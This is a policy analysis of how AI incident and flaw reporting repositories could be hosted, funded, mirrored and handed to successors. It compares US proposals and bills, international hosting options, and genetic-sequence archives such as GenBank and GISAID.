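A host with good rules can still lose its funding, its political support or its access to AI models. If several bodies share the work, one can fail without ending the whole collection. They can also specialise. A regulator can demand reports from developers, a confidential scheme can take reports from employees who fear their managers, and a nonprofit can handle publication. The drawbacks are duplicated work and slower publication.

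### Four proposals for the United States

CSET's 2024 proposal for a hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting would divide the collection of reports but keep one set of minimum requirements. One government body would set these requirements, and other agencies and private organisations would adapt them, an arrangement CSET calls "federated". Companies would normally send mandatory reports to a government agency. Voluntary reports could also go to a professional group, and the public would have its own channel. After a significant incident, an independent board would look for the cause, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash.

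CSET wants common requirements because US states adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, which made it difficult to build a national dataset. The main objection to its plan is that it doesn't settle who would keep or publish the combined records, because CSET left the choice of data and the rules for sharing it to a later paper. The single standard is also a risk, because a government that narrowed the definition of an incident would narrow it for every recipient at once.

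*Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, Castro's commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, suggests that agencies that already track unsafe products add details about AI to their own databases, which NIST would then combine. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, would keep its recall records but note when AI had made a product unsafe. This would require fewer new offices, but the combined database would have the same gaps and delays as the agencies' records.

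The Federation of American Scientists and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation prefer a single recipient. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary AI incident reporting hub at one federal agency, probably NIST, for $10 million to $25 million a year. Contributors could reveal their names only to the hub's staff. The government would see the full data, and the public would usually see a less detailed version. As an incentive, the hub could give earlier or fuller access to the data to companies that let it share redacted reports with other contributors.

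The main objection to the hub is that NIST may lack the capacity for it. NIST's vulnerability database already had a backlog in 2024, which the programme's manager blamed on budget cuts, flat staffing and more email, according to Dark Reading's *Congress Advances Bill to Add AI to National Vulnerability Database*. Robusto argues in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* that creating the hub by law would give people confidence in its longevity and security. A law can require confidentiality, but Congress would still have to fund the staff every year.

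The hub's confidentiality would also be incomplete, because Croxton and colleagues would let its staff share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retribution against companies that reported voluntarily. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise against reporting unless the law barred those agencies from using the information.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wants a national database with both compulsory and voluntary reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary.

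Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that sweeping requirements would burden companies, produce information of little use and invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie, who directs the Future Society's work on US AI governance, replied that taking part would help a company show in court that it had acted reasonably. That is plausible for a company that reported a fault and fixed it. If the company reported a fault but did nothing about it, a plaintiff could use the report to show that the company knew of the danger.

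Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* deals mainly with flaws that outside researchers find. The same flaw often exists in several companies' models, but a researcher may tell only one company. The paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to all the affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would see the report after a delay, which the centre could extend if a developer needed more time for a fix.

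People from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, helped write the paper behind this plan. The main objection is that the centre would hold a list of unfixed weaknesses in many products, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The centre would need expensive security, and Longpre and Appel's summary of the plan doesn't name a host or give a budget.

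In this table, a dash means that the works named above leave the point open.

| Proposal | Receives reports | Stores them | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CSET's hybrid** | Government agencies, professional groups and a channel for the public | – | – |
| **Incident reporting hub** | One federal agency, probably NIST | The same agency | The agency, usually in less detail |
| **Future Society's database** | The federal government | A national database | – |
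| **Disclosure Coordination Center** | The centre | The centre | The centre, after a delay |

### What Congress had done by late 2026

Congress had created none of these systems by the end of November 2026. A House committee had taken a step toward the hub two years earlier, when it approved the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. The bill asked NIST to develop a process for voluntary reports of AI security incidents, but did not ask it to run a full repository. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, put the work at three employees and $3 million over five years, or about $0.6 million a year, which is far less than the hub would need.

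The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. One of its sponsors, Deborah Ross, has since proposed the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would support the voluntary reporting and tracking of flaws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The proposed act covers a similar subject to Longpre and Appel's plan.

Other bills would make reporting compulsory, as the Future Society wants for the most serious events. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a June 2026 bill that would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

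The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These accounts of the two bills mention no public repository for the reports.

The FRONTIER Act could also reduce the number of hosts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Developers would have fewer offices to report to, but a change in federal policy could then affect reports from the whole country. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was revising it to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

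Another bill would establish CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, in law. The House Science Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The bill would give a likely federal host a firmer legal basis, though Congress would have to approve the spending separately. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

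In a June executive order, the White House told several agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). This is closer to a coordination centre, but only for security. It would be a natural place to report a flaw that lets an attacker steal data, but probably not one that makes a chatbot give bad medical advice.

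### A host that several countries could accept

Governments may not trust another country's agency with records about their own companies. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, discusses a similar problem with a yearly scientific report on advanced AI, which the UK had started and which needed a permanent host.

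The paper rates three candidates on four criteria. Competence covers money, contacts and expertise. Independence means no single government, company or viewpoint controls the host. Robustness means political or commercial disputes don't distort its work. Global inclusiveness requires support from a wide range of countries, including at least those most involved in developing advanced AI.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
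|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network of AI safety institutes** | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| **OECD** | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| **International Science Council** | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes had technical staff and close contact with developers, but they represented a small group of mostly wealthy, friendly countries. The OECD had long produced yearly technical reports, but it needs consensus among 38 governments, and China is not a member. The International Science Council, a nongovernmental body of scientific organisations from around the world, had the widest reach. However, it often raises money one project at a time, and it might have less influence over developers than a government body would.

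Pouget and colleagues describe these ratings as initial and relative. The institutes' strong rating for robustness now seems too high, since the British and American institutes both changed their names and priorities in 2025.

Because no candidate does well on every criterion, the paper recommends two processes. The United Nations would produce a broad report with governments deeply involved, while independent scientists would write a narrower one every year. The UN's main model would be the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve its summaries line by line. Their approval gives the findings political weight, but each assessment cycle usually takes five to seven years.

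The two processes could share advisers and sign a formal agreement, but the scientists shouldn't have to wait for the UN before publishing. Something like this arrangement now exists. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and the second edition of the UK-backed report came out in February 2026.

A repository would need to divide the work differently because it makes decisions about individual records. If 38 governments had to agree on each entry, any of them could block one to protect a domestic company. They could instead agree on the definitions and leave the entries to independent editors. The paper also suggests trusted intermediaries that would collect developers' private data, including evaluation results, and filter or anonymise it before publication. National AI institutes could do this for an international repository without controlling what it published.

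### Copies, identifiers and a successor

With an open licence, a rescuer doesn't need permission from a host that has closed or changed its mind. But a host can license only material it has the rights to, which doesn't include newspaper articles copied into an incident database. For those, a rescuer might have to rely on the editors' summaries and links to the originals.

Someone also has to maintain a mirror, which is safest in another country, with a different infrastructure provider and an account that the host's staff can't delete. If a repository adds 2,000 records a year and is mirrored weekly, a sudden failure would lose at most about 38 records. The mirror must also keep old versions. Otherwise, if a host deleted an entry under pressure, the mirror would delete it too within a week.

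Permanent identifiers keep citations working after a move. A digital object identifier (DOI), for example, is a code that a registry links to a record's current web address. When the record moves, whoever manages the registration updates the address, and old citations lead to the new one. Papers with Code's leaderboards relied on ordinary web addresses, so their links broke when Meta closed the site. A DOI will also fail if nobody updates its address, so a successor needs authority over the registration.

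The host should name that successor while the host is still running well, and get the successor's agreement in writing. The agreement could take effect if the host becomes insolvent or adds no records for 60 days. It should transfer the web address, the repository's name, the identifiers and the editing software, since a new operator could lose weeks recreating any of them. As with a sale, confidential reports should pass to the successor only if the submission terms allow it.

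The successor could also be the outside body that must approve any sale of these assets. Without a required approval, a failing host might sell its web address to pay a bill. In the US, a charity that closes must leave its remaining assets for charitable or public purposes, but the recipient might know nothing about AI.

An orderly closure also costs money. If four employees each earn $8,000 a month and need three months to finish open cases and hand over their work, their pay comes to $96,000. Lawyers and moving files might add $20,000, and keeping a read-only copy online for ten years another $30,000, for a total of $146,000. The host should keep this money separate from its ordinary reserves, because managers trying to save a failing organisation may otherwise spend it on one more month of normal work.

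### Two ways to share genetic sequences

Biologists have tried both a divided archive and a centrally controlled one. The divided one consists of GenBank in the US, the European Nucleotide Archive in the UK and the DNA Data Bank of Japan, which have worked together since the 1980s. A scientist can send a genetic sequence to any of them, and they exchange new records daily. Each sequence gets a number that works in all three. Anyone can download and reuse the data without an account. The archives depend on different governments and institutions, so a budget cut in one country would not take the whole collection offline.

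The archive that received a sequence is responsible for changes to it, which avoids conflicting versions. AI repositories that exchange records could adopt the same rule. If a German host received an incident report and a Japanese host held a copy, only the German host would edit the entry, and the Japanese host would forward any complaints to the German one.

A submitter can still withdraw data after it has been shared. In June 2020, the US National Institutes of Health removed early coronavirus sequences from its archive at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. A year later Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, recovered some of the files from Google's cloud storage and reconstructed 13 partial sequences. The researchers were entitled to ask for the removal, but without the files in cloud storage, other scientists might not have been able to examine the data.

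GISAID, which opened in 2008, controls access centrally. It began with influenza, after Indonesia and other countries had objected that foreign scientists and companies benefited from their virus samples and gave little in return. Users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and try to collaborate with them. Users may not pass the data to people without accounts. Laboratories have used GISAID to share more than 15 million coronavirus genomes.

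In January 2021, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking laboratories to put their coronavirus sequences in the open archives. They argued that GISAID's restrictions slowed research because scientists couldn't freely republish the sequences behind their results.

A sharper dispute arose in March 2023 over swabs from the Huanan market in Wuhan, which many early COVID-19 patients had visited. Chinese researchers had uploaded genetic data from the swabs to GISAID, and scientists abroad found raccoon dog DNA in some of the samples. After they contacted the Chinese team, the data disappeared from view. When the scientists abroad published their own report, GISAID suspended their accounts, saying they had broken its terms. They denied this and said they had tried to collaborate. GISAID soon restored their access, but the following month Science reported that other researchers had also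 lost access, and raised questions about how GISAID was run.

GISAID argues that its rules persuade people to share. Laboratories in poorer countries may need months to analyse their own data, and a better-equipped group could publish first if the data were open to all. The size of the collection suggests that many laboratories value this protection, although some would have shared their sequences anyway.

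The open archives' approach suits evaluation results better, because most independent testers want others to read and reuse their work. Central control could be useful for the logs of a serious incident, which a developer might share only with approved researchers. But in the Huanan dispute, GISAID wrote the terms, decided that users had broken them and imposed the penalty. An AI repository that restricts access should let suspended users appeal to someone outside the host.

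### Five events and three arrangements

Three hypothetical arrangements illustrate what dividing the work adds. In the first, one nonprofit collects and publishes everything. In the second, one government agency does this, and the law requires developers to report to it. In the third, a regulator receives compulsory reports and a confidential centre receives voluntary ones. A nonprofit publishes edited records from both, along with incidents reported in the press and evaluation results. A university library in another country keeps a mirror and has agreed to take over publication if the nonprofit fails.

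All three arrangements have an open licence and a weekly outside copy that keeps old versions. Records that are already public would therefore survive all five events, except any added since the last copy and any that a court orders every host to remove. The table shows what would happen to new and disputed records.

| Event | Single nonprofit | Single agency | Divided arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
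| **Main funder leaves** | New records stop when reserves run out | Developers still have to report, but the agency may stop publishing | If the nonprofit loses its funder, the library takes over; if the centre does, voluntary reports stop |
| **Government changes policy** | Records from testers and the press continue | The agency may remove some kinds of record and stop adding them | The regulator may stop supplying some records; the nonprofit continues with other sources |
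| **Developer ends access** | No new tests of its unreleased models | Tests continue only if the agency can order access | As for the agency, if the regulator can share its results |
| **Developer sues over an entry** | The entry may come down, and legal costs may stop new records | The entry is more likely to stay, but officials may become cautious | The nonprofit faces the same risk; the others keep collecting |
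| **Platform sold** | The site may go offline while staff rebuild it elsewhere | The same, if the agency uses a commercial platform | The library's copy stays online while the nonprofit moves |

The licence and the outside copy protect old records well, and a single host can have both at little cost. Dividing the work mainly helps keep new records coming, and it helps less if the hosts share a weakness. For instance, if the government funds both the regulator and the confidential centre, one budget cut could stop both compulsory and voluntary reports. The centre would be safer with money from several sources, even if the regulator had more to spare.

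Dividing the work between hosts helps least when a developer ends access to a model. Lau and colleagues report that US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. While access was withdrawn, a tester who relied on it couldn't have rerun a disputed evaluation, even if many hosts held copies of the result.

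Copies can also cause harm. If a court finds that an incident report falsely accuses someone, the accusation will stay online unless the library hides its copy too. But if the library deletes whatever the nonprofit asks, a developer could get both copies removed by pressuring the nonprofit alone. The library's agreement with the nonprofit could require it to hide an entry after a final court ruling or when the nonprofit shows that the evidence was false, and to keep a private copy where the law allows. The library would also need its own legal advice, because its country may have stricter defamation laws.

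Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face shows how little a repository can rely on knowing who will run its platform. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, following lobbying by President Trump. A repository with a tested copy elsewhere can wait to see how the new owner behaves and leave if necessary.

### The cost of duplication and delay

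Dividing the work between hosts creates extra work, and the amount depends on how often the bodies handle the same event. Suppose 2,000 events are reported each year, and checking a report takes two hours. A single host would spend 4,000 hours checking them. In the divided arrangement, 300 of the events reach both the regulator and the confidential centre, and each checks them without knowing about the other's report, so there are 2,300 checks, which take 4,600 hours. The nonprofit then spends 15 minutes on each report looking for duplicates, which adds 575 hours.

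The total is 5,175 hours, or 29% more than the single host needs. At $60 an hour, the extra time costs $70,500 a year. Suppose also that two additional offices, with their own managers, insurance and security, cost $300,000, and the library charges $20,000. Dividing the work would then cost $390,500 a year more, mostly because of the offices. Giving the work to bodies that already have offices, such as an existing regulator and an established reporting scheme, would be much cheaper.

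The delay depends mainly on the handovers. A single host might take ten days to check and publish a report. In the divided arrangement, the first recipient might also take ten days and then send its reports to the nonprofit once a week, so a report would wait 3.5 days on average. If the nonprofit needed five more days to look for duplicates and edit the entry, publication would take an average of 18.5 days in total. Daily handovers would reduce that to about 15.5 days, but a legal review of confidential material could add weeks.

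An extra week's delay matters little for most records. But if a medical chatbot is recommending dangerous doses, the first body to learn of it should be free to warn the developer and hospitals the same day, before anyone has written a public entry.
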